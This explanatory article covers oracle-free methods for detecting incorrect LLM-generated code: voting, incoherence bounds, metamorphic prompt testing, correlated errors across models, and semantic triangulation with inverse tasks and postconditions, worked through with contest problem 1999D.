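# Detecting hallucinated code without a reference solution by checking consistency across transformed tasks

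## The problem: judging generated code when nothing correct is at hand

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user supplies. Because its training text includes source code, it can turn a request in ordinary language into a working program. But a generated program may run without errors and still return wrong answers, and the person who asked for it often has no correct program or trusted tests to check it against.

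Researchers in software engineering have looked for checks that need no correct program. In one approach, they alter the task in a controlled way, have the model solve the altered task too, and test whether the two programs are related as correct solutions must be. If the task is to encode a message, the altered task might be to decode one, and decoding an encoded message should return the original. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a general theory and a working tool on this idea in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*.

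### Programs as draws from a distribution

A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so identical requests can produce different programs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out that the variation can persist even when the software always takes the most probable token, because of details of implementation and hardware. We can treat the model as a probability distribution over programs. Given a task description d, it produces program p with probability m(p | d), and each request is one draw.

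"Hallucinated code" here means generated code that looks plausible but does not do what the task asks. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) use the same broad definition in *CodeTD*, arguing that the outcome matters in practice whatever its cause. Some authors use the term more narrowly. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, for example, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reserve it for confident but unfounded output and exclude ordinary mistakes.

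Most wrong programs show no visible sign of error. Voronkova and colleagues attribute about 78% of incorrect generated programs to logical errors, where the code runs but does not transform the input as the prompt specifies. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) examined the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. They observed errors in 24 programs, and all were logical errors, so checking for crashes would have caught none of them. Tools that scan source code for known bug patterns do little better, because they have no information about the task.

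### The oracle problem

To detect a wrong answer, a tester needs an oracle, which is anything that can determine whether a program's output is right, such as a reference solution or a trusted set of tests with expected results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the need with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it correctly returns "false", but only someone who already knows the rule about centuries can tell that this is right. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs the right outputs are unknown in advance and laborious to work out by hand. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

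Code generation makes the problem harder. Researchers can score a model on a benchmark such as HumanEval because it comes with reference solutions. But as Wang and Zhu observe, a user who had a reference solution would not need to ask for the program. Tests may also be missing, incomplete, laborious to write, or unsafe to run. The user can always read the code, but for a professional developer this often takes more effort than writing the program from scratch.

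A model can also supply the oracle, by writing tests or by judging outputs directly. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles, and just over half of them work without a specification. They argue that an oracle deserves only as much trust as its source. When the source is agreement between several programs, they rank an independently developed program highest and a set of programs from one model lowest, because programs from one model are the least independent of each other. This ranking is a conceptual claim, and they did not measure error rates. Still, the concern behind it applies to any check built from a model's own output, because the check may contain the same mistake as the program.

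### Equivalent programs, and tasks with several right answers

Two programs p and q are semantically equivalent, written p ≡ q, when p(i) = q(i) for every valid input i, regardless of how the code is written. For example, a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbours can be equivalent to one that merges sorted halves. Programs that are equivalent to each other form an equivalence class, and the probability of a class is the chance that a single program sampled from the model belongs to it.

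No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. The obstacle is Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which rules out a general procedure for any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, meet the same obstacle when they ask whether a program is correct on all inputs, and they replace the question with one about a typical input. Let Π be a program drawn from the model, f* the correct function and X an input drawn from a distribution that represents expected use. The model's error on the task is then

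P( Π(X) ≠ f*(X) ),

the chance that a random program is wrong on a random input. If this number is above zero, the model certainly produces some incorrect programs. If it is zero, a program may still fail on inputs outside the chosen distribution.

Dai and colleagues take a similarly practical approach, running both programs on model-generated inputs and counting them as equivalent if the outputs match and both finish within a time limit. A single differing output on a valid input proves that the programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs do not prove equivalence. The test will count a wrong program as equivalent to correct ones if its bug appears only on other inputs. In their experiments, each program had 23 or 24 valid test inputs on average, and these exercised roughly 81% to 87% of the code.

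Judging a program is also harder when its task allows several outputs or several readings. A description d determines a set of acceptable input–output pairs, and a program p is correct when every pair (i, p(i)) belongs to that set. Dai and colleagues call a task exact when each input has one acceptable output. "Multiply two numbers" is exact, since 2 and 3 must give 6. A task is inexact when it leaves open a detail that does not matter, which is often what the user wants. For example, "return a positive element of a given set" allows either 1 or 3 for the set {1, −1, 3}. A description is ambiguous when it admits a reading that its writer did not intend, which is usually a fault in the description. In "find three distinct elements of a list that sum to zero", the word "distinct" could refer to positions or to values, so the list [0, 0, 0] has a solution if it means positions but none if it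 means values.

All correct programs for an exact task belong to one equivalence class. Correct programs for an inexact task can belong to many classes, so two of them may disagree on an input. A method can therefore treat disagreement as proof of error only if the task is exact.

It is unclear how common inexact tasks are. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built the *CodeElo* benchmark from problems on the programming-contest site CodeForces, estimate that about 30% of contest problems lack a unique correct output and so need a special program to judge the answers. Dai and colleagues applied a stricter filter to the benchmark's 408 problems and found 64 whose statements explicitly allow several answers. Removing those where the only choice was between "YES" and "Yes" left 31, or about 8% of the benchmark. Dai and colleagues also speculate that most everyday requests for code are inexact,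 since users rarely specify details such as the order of results. That seems likely, but they did not measure it.

### From changing an input to changing the task

Software testers had a partial answer to the oracle problem long before language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using the result of one test to construct another whose result must be related to the first. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the exact value of sin(x) for a given x, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. The tester can run the program on x and on π − x, and if the two outputs differ by more than rounding, the program has a bug. A metamorphic relation is a known rule of this kind for how outputs must change or stay the same when an input changes.

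One of the original examples concerns shortest paths in a network whose links run both ways. Confirming that a program has found the shortest route from x to y is hard in a large network, but it is easy to ask for the shortest route from y back to x, which must have the same length. Chen and colleagues showed that this check exposes a faulty update step in one program.

Zheng and colleagues stress in their formal definition that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, but it is rarely a sufficient one. For example, a "sine" program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Passing a check is weaker evidence of correctness when more wrong programs would also pass it.

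Finding a relation also takes work. The sine rule is useless for a program that sorts names, and a model may be asked for any kind of program. Wang and Zhu avoided this problem by applying metamorphic testing to the model itself. In ordinary metamorphic testing, the system under test is a program, and the tester changes the program's input. In their version, the system under test is the model, its input is the task description, and its output is a program. One relation then works for every task: descriptions with the same meaning should lead to programs with the same behaviour. They reworded each description, had the model write a program for each wording, and ran all the programs on the same inputs.

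Metamorphic testing of code models usually measures robustness, meaning whether a model's output stays stable under small changes to its input. All 45 studies that Asgari, de Koning and colleagues reviewed in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) measured this. Wang and Zhu aimed instead to judge one particular program that somebody intends to use.

Rewording a task description leaves the task the same, but other changes to the description can produce a new task with a different solution. Correct solutions to the two tasks only need to have a known relation that can be checked, as an encoder and a decoder do.

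### A running example: problem 1999D

Contest problem 1999D, which Dai and colleagues take from CodeElo, shows most of these difficulties at once. The input is a string s of lowercase letters and question marks, and a string t of lowercase letters. The program must replace each "?" in s with a letter so that t becomes a subsequence of s, meaning that its letters appear in s in order, possibly with other letters between them. If no replacement works, the program must report that. The task is inexact, since for s = "??" and t = "a", both "aa" and "ab" are acceptable.

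OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that later ones have far surpassed, rarely solved it. By repeated sampling, Dai and colleagues estimated that a draw gives a correct program with probability 0.07. The most common wrong behaviour has probability 0.23. Reduced to its core, the wrong program works like this, with k counting how many letters of t it has dealt with:

```python
def wrong(s, t):
    out, k = "", 0
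    for c in s:
        if c == "?" and k < len(t):
            out += t[k]
            k += 1
        elif c == "?":
            out += "a"
        else:
            out += c          # k stays the same even if c == t[k]
    return out if is_subsequence(t, out) else None
```

The correct program has one more case, at the top of the loop:

```python
def correct(s, t):
    out, k = "", 0
    for c in s:
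        if k < len(t) and c == t[k]:
            out += c
            k += 1            # a letter already in s counts as a match
        elif c == "?" and k < len(t):
            out += t[k]
            k += 1
        elif c == "?":
            out += "a"
        else:
            out += c
    return out if k == len(t) else None
```

The two programs part ways on s = "ab??e" and t = "abcde".

| Character of s | Wrong program writes | k afterwards | Correct program writes | k afterwards |
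|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | a | 1 |
| b | b | 0 | b | 2 |
| ? | a | 1 | c | 3 |
| ? | b | 2 | d | 4 |
| e | e | 2 | e | 5 |

The correct program matches the "a" and "b" already in s, replaces the question marks with "c" and "d", matches the final "e" and returns "abcde". The wrong program ignores the letters already there and replaces the question marks with "a" and "b". This produces "ababe", which doesn't contain "abcde" as a subsequence, so the program reports that no solution exists.

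This bug is easy to miss. The wrong program tests its string before returning it, so every string it returns is valid, and its only errors are false reports that no replacement works. Checking only the returned strings would never catch the bug. Disproving a false report requires finding a replacement that works, and the number of candidates grows 26-fold with each question mark. The bug also doesn't appear on every input. Whenever s has at least as many question marks as t has letters, the wrong program can write out all of t and succeeds. For example, both programs return "xbxaa" on "?????" and "xbx".

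The contest statement lists "ab??e" and "abcde" among its sample cases, with the expected answer, so running the samples would expose this program's error. A user's request may not include samples. Without them, the most obvious remaining evidence is how often each behaviour occurs among the generated programs. Thirty draws from GPT-4o would contain about seven programs with the dominant error and about two correct ones, so plurality voting, which returns a program from the largest equivalence class, would tend to choose a program with that error.

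## Comparing programs written for the same task, repeated or reworded

### Voting among samples

Plurality voting, which takes a program from the largest group with matching outputs, requires only repeated sampling. It assumes that a well-trained model is more likely to produce the correct behaviour than any single wrong one. The correct programs don't need to be a majority. If a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 80 wrong behaviours, each wrong behaviour has a probability of 1%, and the correct group will almost certainly be the largest among 100 samples.

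The vote fails when one error is more common than the correct behaviour, and a larger sample does not help. As the sample grows, each class's share approaches its probability, so the most probable class wins whether or not it is correct. On problem 1999D, the dominant error has probability 0.23 and the correct behaviour 0.07, so drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the error.

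Inexact tasks cause a different failure because they split the correct programs among several classes. Suppose 60% of the programs for a task are correct but are split evenly among three classes, while 30% share one error. Each correct class then holds only 20% of the programs, so the vote selects a program with the error.

Plurality voting returns a program even when every sample is wrong. Across the combinations of models and tasks that Dai and colleagues tested, the largest class was wrong in 52% of cases. When at least one sample was correct, though, a wrong class outnumbered every correct class only 12% of the time. Leaving ties aside, these figures imply that every sample was wrong in about 45% of cases. Most of the wrong votes therefore happened when there was no correct program to choose, and the best response would have been to abstain by returning no program.

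Majority voting is a stricter variant that returns a program only if its class holds at least half of the sample, and otherwise abstains. On 1999D it abstains, so it avoids the most common error but also does not return the correct program. The threshold does not prevent a mistake that the model makes more than half the time. On the 31 inexact contest tasks that Dai and colleagues collected, only one in eight of the programs that majority voting selected from the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was correct.

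### Incoherence: disagreement as a lower bound on error

Voting uses agreement to choose a program. Disagreement is also informative, because it can show that a model makes mistakes on a task. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, define a model's incoherence on a task as

I = P( Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X) ),

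the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Anyone can estimate it by running programs, without knowing a single correct answer. The error, E = P( Π(X) ≠ f*(X) ), does require the correct function f*. The two quantities are related by the inequality I ≤ 2E.

The proof is short. Suppose two programs give different outputs on an input x. Only one output is correct, so at least one of the programs must be wrong on x. Disagreement can therefore occur only when the first program is wrong or the second is, and the chance of either event is at most the sum of their separate chances:

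P( Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X) ) ≤ P( Π₁(X) ≠ f*(X) ) + P( Π₂(X) ≠ f*(X) ) = E + E.

Both terms equal E because both programs come from the same distribution.

If the incoherence is 0.3, for example, the error is at least 0.15. If the error is zero, the incoherence is zero too, so even one observed disagreement proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. Valentin and colleagues describe this as having no false positives. The guarantee applies to the model's behaviour on the task, but a disagreement does not show which of the two programs is wrong, and most programs for the task may still be correct.

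A related calculation gives the number of trials needed to detect incoherence. In each trial, the user draws two fresh programs and one input and compares the outputs. If the incoherence is at least ε, the chance that N trials all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.05, getting this chance below 5% takes 59 trials, which would require 118 programs for one task. Valentin and colleagues therefore drew a fixed pool of programs in their experiments and compared random pairs from it.

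The bound works in only one direction, because error can be high when incoherence is low. For example, a model might write programs from one wrong class with probability 0.9 and from one correct class with probability 0.1. If the two classes differ on every input, the error is 0.9, but two programs disagree only when one comes from each class, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

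| Probability of the wrong class (the error) | Incoherence | Error that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | at least 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | at least 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | at least 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 | at least 0 |

Incoherence here is the same for a model that is right 90% of the time as for one that is wrong 90% of the time, and it is zero for a model that always makes the same mistake.

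The proof also depends on each input having a single correct output, so it does not cover inexact tasks. For example, when programs must return a positive element of the input {1, −1, 3}, half may return 1 and half may return 3. The incoherence on this input is then 0.5, although every program is correct. Valentin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming one correct function per task.

### How much incoherence detects

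Valentin and colleagues measured how often the method detects errors, using 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP, a crowd-sourced set of basic Python exercises. For each task, they sampled 10 programs and generated 1,000 inputs by mutating the benchmark's own test inputs. They used the reference solutions to find the tasks on which a model made errors. On average, the sampled programs disagreed with each other on 69% of these tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval.

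The remaining third is a real gap. Valentin and colleagues still measured a mean error of 19% on MBPP tasks where the samples never disagreed, compared with 30% over all MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Some of this error may come from faults in the benchmarks. If a reference solution is wrong, correct programs that all agree will appear to share a mistake.

Detection also varied widely between models. On HumanEval, the detection rate was 92% for a small Llama model from Meta, but 30% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the two models with the lowest error. High accuracy does not by itself explain the low detection, since DeepSeek's R1 had the third-lowest error and 75% detection. The two Claude models were unusually consistent in their mistakes. Opus, for example, had a mean error of 6.3% but a mean incoherence of 0.7%.

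Sampling more programs, and more varied ones, reveals more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks on which the model made errors. Ten programs detected 72%, and 50 detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the sampling software choose less probable tokens more often, increased detection from 54% to 81%. Using 100 times as many test inputs increased it only from 68% to 74%.

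Incoherence did much better at comparing models. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any error, and again by the share with any disagreement between programs. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean the same order. This could make it possible to benchmark models on tasks without a reference solution. Such a ranking would still overrate a model that repeats its mistakes, and it doesn't show whether a particular program is safe to use.

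### Metamorphic prompt testing

One way to get more varied programs is to vary the request. Wang and Zhu did this in their metamorphic prompt testing, which checks one "target" program as follows:

1. The model writes the target program from the original description.
2. The same model rewords the description several times. The function's name, its input and output types and any worked examples stay as they were, so that all the programs can run on the same inputs.
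3. The model writes one program for each reworded description.
4. A testing tool generates up to 20 inputs, chosen to exercise as much of the target program's code as possible.
5. All the programs run on these inputs. A program from a reworded description counts as dissenting if its output differs from the target's on at least one input.
6. If more than half of these programs dissent, the method reports the target as wrong.

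The majority rule allows for bad paraphrases. A rewording that accidentally changes the task may produce a program that disagrees with a correct target, which would raise a false alarm if one disagreement were enough.

With five reworded prompts, the method caught 18 of the 24 wrong programs that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval. It also flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones. Of the 134 programs that passed the check, 128 (about 96%) were correct, compared with 85% of all 164. These results date from 2024 and are mainly of historical interest, since the strongest models now solve nearly all of HumanEval.

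When Wang and Zhu used three reworded prompts, their method caught only 58% of the wrong programs. Using seven prompts instead of five caught no more wrong programs and raised more false alarms. Reporting an error after any disagreement raised the detection rate to 83%, but it also flagged 22% of the correct programs.

One variant gave the model the original prompt five times instead of rewording it. It still caught 14 of the 24 wrong programs (58%), with slightly fewer false alarms. Repeated sampling therefore accounted for most of the method's detections, and rewording caught four more wrong programs. That gain is uncertain because the experiment had so few errors.

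The failures show two ways rewording can go wrong. One HumanEval exercise asks for the number of n-digit positive integers that start or end with 1. Its paraphrases were nearly identical to the original, with changes such as "total amount" for "total quantity", and all the programs were wrong in the same way.

Another exercise asks for a function that removes every element occurring more than once, so [1, 2, 2, 3] should become [1, 3]. Some paraphrases asked the model to "eliminate any duplicate integers", which most people would take to mean keeping one copy of each, giving [1, 2, 3]. Wang and Zhu attribute the resulting false alarm to the paraphrases being so similar that their programs shared an error, but the change in meaning seems at least as important. Rewording a task more freely adds variety but risks describing a different task.

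### Why shared mistakes survive

Let d be a description and d′ a rewording with the same meaning. If the model correctly interprets both as the same task, the distributions m(p | d) and m(p | d′) will be almost the same, so a program written from d′ is little more than another sample for d. Rewording can remove a mistake caused by an awkward phrase, but not one caused by the problem itself. In 1999D, the common error is to forget that letters already present in s can match letters of t. Both programmers and models can make that mistake even when the problem is stated clearly.

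Two programs can be more likely to agree on an error than on the correct behaviour. If rewording leaves GPT-4o's probabilities on 1999D unchanged, agreement on the most common error is about eleven times as likely as agreement on the correct behaviour (0.23² against 0.07²). The method also becomes less able to detect errors as models become less sensitive to wording, which is otherwise an improvement.

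Comparing programs from different models might help if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the one third expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

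Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than other models did. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore provide less variety than it appears to. Shared errors also affected grading when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. Wrong answers that both models gave counted as correct, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge.

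The comparison with random choice probably overstates how unusual this overlap is. Multiple-choice questions often contain one tempting wrong option, so even people answering independently would agree more often than random guessers. The cause hardly matters for voting, because a shared wrong answer gets more votes whatever the reason for the agreement. A bigger limitation is that the questions were not programming tasks. There are far more ways to write a wrong program than to pick a wrong option, so accidental agreement should be rarer in code.

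Experiments on code nevertheless find that programs written separately for the same task share mistakes. These experiments build on N-version programming, a method older than language models, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets up a similar test for twelve models and 224 problems. It attributes shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

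Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They produced 69 versions using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests were then run on one million random inputs.

Suppose the versions fail independently, and let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which version i fails. The chance that no version fails on an input is then the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that at least two fail is 1 minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts that at least two versions will fail on about 115 of the million inputs, but Ron and colleagues observed 429. The failures came from a few recurring bugs, which appeared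 across different agents and languages, and most traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no observed failures. The other groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single version. We would expect this pattern if voting removes errors that only one member of a group makes and keeps those that two members share.

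These conditions favored voting much more than those of 1999D did. The average version was already right on more than 99.9% of inputs, so correct outputs usually had a majority. Ron and colleagues also screened the versions against a reference implementation, which a user without an oracle could not do.

### Two small changes that add little

If ordinary paraphrases are too similar, a larger change to the prompt might help. Dai and colleagues tested two such changes with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 recent contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In the first, they translated each problem from English into Chinese and checked whether programs written from the two versions were equivalent. Translation changes almost every token of the description without changing the task.

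A program that matched one written from the Chinese version of the task was only slightly more likely to be correct than a program chosen without any check. When Dai and colleagues used the matches to select a program for each task, the results did not differ significantly from those of plurality voting. With GPT-4o, the translation check used more than twice as many tokens as plurality voting, and with Gemini it used about nine times as many.

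The second candidate made a trivial change to the task, shifting some quantity by one, and checked that the programs changed accordingly. For example, a task that asks how many primes lie below n could become one that asks for that number plus one. A correct solution to the new task must always return one more than a correct solution to the original. This check did no better than translation. A model can solve the altered task by writing its usual program and adding one at the end, so if it wrongly counts 1 as a prime, both programs contain the same mistake and their outputs still differ by one.

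## Hyperproperties: the relation that must hold between solutions to two tasks

A model can repeat its mistakes after a task is translated or given an off-by-one change, because it is still solving essentially the same problem. A larger change might lead it to make different mistakes on the two tasks. But the two programs will then do different things, so a tester needs a rule for how correct solutions to the two tasks relate. Dai and colleagues call this rule a hyperproperty, a term borrowed from computer security research.

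### Conditions on more than one execution

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term for requirements that can't be checked one execution at a time. They represent an execution by its trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. A trace property is a condition on one trace, and a system has the property if all its traces meet the condition. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because a single execution that breaks the rule shows that the system violates it.

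Determinism, by contrast, cannot be judged from a single execution. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. A program that returns 7 for the input 5 may be deterministic, but if another execution returns 8 for the same input, it is not. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a security version of this requirement, in which executions that look the same to an ordinary user at the start must continue to look the same, whatever secret data they involve. Another of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all executions, where one slow response is acceptable if enough others are fast.

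A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's executions. The metamorphic relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) is one, because it links two executions of one program. It is easy to test, since two finite executions are enough to disprove it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any hyperproperty that can be disproved this way is equivalent to a trace property of a larger system made of two copies of the original running side by side.

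Dai and colleagues use "hyperproperty" for a relation between two different programs, which verification researchers more often call a relational property. Clarkson and Schneider's original theory allows this use because it treats several systems as parts of one combined system. A policy can then cover all of them, for example by requiring that they do the same job with different implementations.

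### The definition of semantic triangulation

Let D be the set of task descriptions and P the set of programs. Dai and colleagues define a semantic triangulation as a pair (τ, φ). The transformation τ : D → D turns a description d into a new description τ(d). The relation φ : P × P → {0, 1} takes one program for each task and returns 1 when the two programs have the required relationship.

To check a program p written for d, the user has the model write a program q from τ(d) and evaluates φ(p, q). If the relation holds, q is a witness for p, meaning a second generated artifact whose agreement with p counts in p's favour. The definition sets three requirements:

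- The transformation must be dissociative, which means that it changes the task so much that the model's mistakes on the two tasks are unlikely to match.
- The relation must be bijection-inducing. It pairs each equivalence class of programs for d with exactly one class for τ(d), and φ(p, q) holds exactly when p and q belong to paired classes.
- The relation must be correctness-coupling, so that correct solutions to d pair with correct solutions to τ(d).

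Suppose, for example, that the task d is to write a program that replaces each letter with the letter three places later in the alphabet, going back to "a" after "z". The transformed task τ(d) is to write a program that recovers the original text. For a solution p to d and a solution q to τ(d), the relation φ(p, q) holds if q(p(x)) = x for every text x.

Assume for now that both programs replace letters one at a time and always return letters. Every encoder that can be undone then has exactly one decoder that undoes it. For example, an encoder that shifts letters by three places pairs with the decoder that shifts them back by three. An encoder that turns two letters into the same letter loses information, so it never passes the check.

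### What a match proves

Suppose that both tasks are exact and φ(p, q) holds. The correct programs for each task form a single class, and correctness-coupling pairs these two classes. If p is correct, q must belong to the class that pairs with p's, which is the correct one. If q is correct, p must be correct too, because no other class of programs for d pairs with q's class. This leaves the following cases:

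| Program for d | Program for τ(d) | Does the relation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Always |
| Correct | Wrong | Never |
| Wrong | Correct | Never |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only if the two errors correspond |

A match therefore means that either both programs are right or both are wrong in corresponding ways, but it does not show which. For example, a model might count the starting letter as the first place and write an encoder that shifts by two. If it makes the same mistake in the decoder, that program will shift back by two, and the pair will pass. A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but the faulty one may be the witness rather than p.

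These conclusions require φ to hold on every valid input, which a limited number of test inputs cannot guarantee.

Dai and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that their relations are bijection-inducing and correctness-coupling. In the Lean proofs, coupling means that if the witness q is correct and φ(p, q) holds, then the program p is correct. In their written definition, coupling means that if p is correct and φ(p, q) holds, then q is correct. The two versions are equivalent for exact tasks, since each task has only one correct class and the pairing is one-to-one. When a task has several correct classes, a relation can satisfy only one of the versions.

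### What goes wrong when a requirement is missing

Without a dissociative transformation, the check reduces to something like voting. The Lean proofs include the case where τ leaves the task unchanged and φ is semantic equivalence, which is the comparison behind plurality voting. This case satisfies both requirements on φ, so only dissociation distinguishes semantic triangulation from comparing repeated samples. Translation and off-by-one changes are not dissociative either, since the model's mistakes carry over to the transformed task.

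A proof about φ cannot establish dissociation, because dissociation depends on which mistakes a particular model makes. Dai and colleagues consider it infeasible to derive a suitable transformation from the model's weights, so they choose transformations by intuition and test them in experiments. Their main intuition is that an inverse task often needs a different algorithm. For example, a parser that reads a data format has little in common with a printer that writes it. But the decoder for the cipher is the encoder with a minus sign in place of a plus, so a miscount could easily affect both.

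When the relation does not induce a bijection, a correct witness can match a wrong program. Suppose the encoder adds three to each character's numeric code but does not wrap from "z" back to "a". It turns "x" into "{", the character after "z" in the standard code table. A decoder that subtracts three and uses remainders to stay within the alphabet turns both "a" and "{" into "x". This decoder is correct, but it also recovers every text from the faulty encoder's output, so it matches two classes of encoders, one right and one wrong. Dai and colleagues rule this out in their inversion check by also requiring the decoder to return different results for different inputs. Their method became less reliable when they removed such conditions.

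A relation that does not hold between correct solutions can reject every correct program and accept wrong ones. Suppose the task is "compute the square of a given number" and the check is a round trip through an inverse program. A correct program returns 4 for both 2 and −2, but the inverse can return only one of these numbers for 4, so the round trip fails on the other. Any squaring program that passes on both inputs must therefore be wrong. For example, the check passes if the model writes a squaring program and an inverse that each return their input unchanged.

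Inexact tasks cause similar trouble. Suppose a task asks for a number that is either one or two greater than the input. One correct program adds one, and a correct program for the inverse task may subtract two. The round trip turns 5 into 4, so the check fails although both programs are correct. Problem 1999D is also inexact, so a plain round trip cannot identify its correct solutions.

### Postconditions as witnesses

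A witness doesn't have to be a program. It can also be a test or a specification, as long as the user has some way to check whether it agrees with p. Dai and colleagues ask which kind of witness w gives the highest value of

P( p is correct | p agrees with w ),

the probability that a program is correct given that it has passed the check. They classify the main candidates as follows:

| Witness | Dissociative? | Bijection-inducing? |
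|---|---|---|
| Another program for the same task | No | Yes |
| Program for the translated task | No | Yes |
| Program for the off-by-one task | No | Yes |
| Generated test | Not classified | No |
| Generated postcondition | Yes | No |
| Program for an inverse task | Yes | Yes |

Postconditions come from Hoare logic, a formal system for reasoning about programs. A Hoare triple {Pre} c {Post} means that if program c starts in a state that satisfies the precondition Pre and finishes, its final state satisfies the postcondition Post. For a program p that only turns valid inputs into outputs, this reduces to a condition Post(i, p(i)) on each input i and its output. Dai and colleagues had the model write such conditions as Python functions that return true or false.

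A Hoare triple is valid whenever the postcondition is true of everything the program does, even if that postcondition rules out very little. The postcondition "True" holds for every program. Less extreme examples of weak postconditions are common. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting as an example. A program that ignores its input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies the condition that the output is in order. A program that reverses the list satisfies the condition that the output has the same elements as the input. Both programs are wrong, and excluding both requires both conditions.

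The main difference from φ is that, under a bijection-inducing relation, a wrong witness can match only one class of wrong programs. A wrong program is much more likely to pass a loose postcondition, which can accept many classes at once.

For example, on problem 1999D, GPT-4o has a 0.73 probability of writing a postcondition that only partly checks the answer "no replacement works". The most common wrong program errs only by giving this answer when a replacement does work, and the postcondition accepts those errors. It also accepts the correct program, so it doesn't help distinguish the two.

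Dai and colleagues give two reasons for such loose conditions. First, complete specifications are hard to write, so people often write ones that are too permissive, and models reproduce this pattern. Second, Hoare logic does not require a postcondition to describe the intended behaviour exactly.

The difficulty of writing a complete postcondition also depends on the task. For sorting, a complete postcondition is short and does not depend on how the program sorts. For 1999D, a complete postcondition would have to determine whether any replacement works, which is most of the original problem. The model can leave that check out, as GPT-4o usually did, or solve the problem again inside the postcondition and risk repeating its mistake.

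A model can make the same mistake in both tasks. In one LiveCodeBench task, the program must select at least as many black balls as white ones. A generated program always selected equal numbers, so it could never choose two black balls and no white one. The model separately generated a postcondition with the same flawed calculation, so the program passed. This example shows that postconditions, which Dai and colleagues classify as dissociative, are dissociative only when the model finds a way to check an answer without computing it again.

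Among the generated postconditions for LiveCodeBench that accepted at least one program, 15% were too loose to distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. In 36% of those cases, the user would have ended up with an incorrect program. This failure could not be detected on tasks where no sampled program was correct.

### What generated tests can do

A test with one input and an expected output is an even weaker check than a good postcondition, because it accepts every program that is right on that input, whatever the program does elsewhere. The expected output is also the model's own prediction, so if it is wrong, the test rejects correct programs. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, note that workflows in which one model writes both the code and the tests rely on the assumption that the tests are independent of the code.

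Property-based tests check a general condition, such as "the output is in order", on many automatically generated inputs, so nobody has to predict the exact outputs. They can miss errors for the same reason that postconditions do, but there is good evidence that they also catch errors that ordinary tests miss.

Holloway, Wang and colleagues had models write property-based tests for HumanEval and for MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP (*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*). They ran the tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the benchmarks' unit tests. Those unit tests compare outputs with expected values. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property-based test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a held-out private test suite still failed a property-based test.

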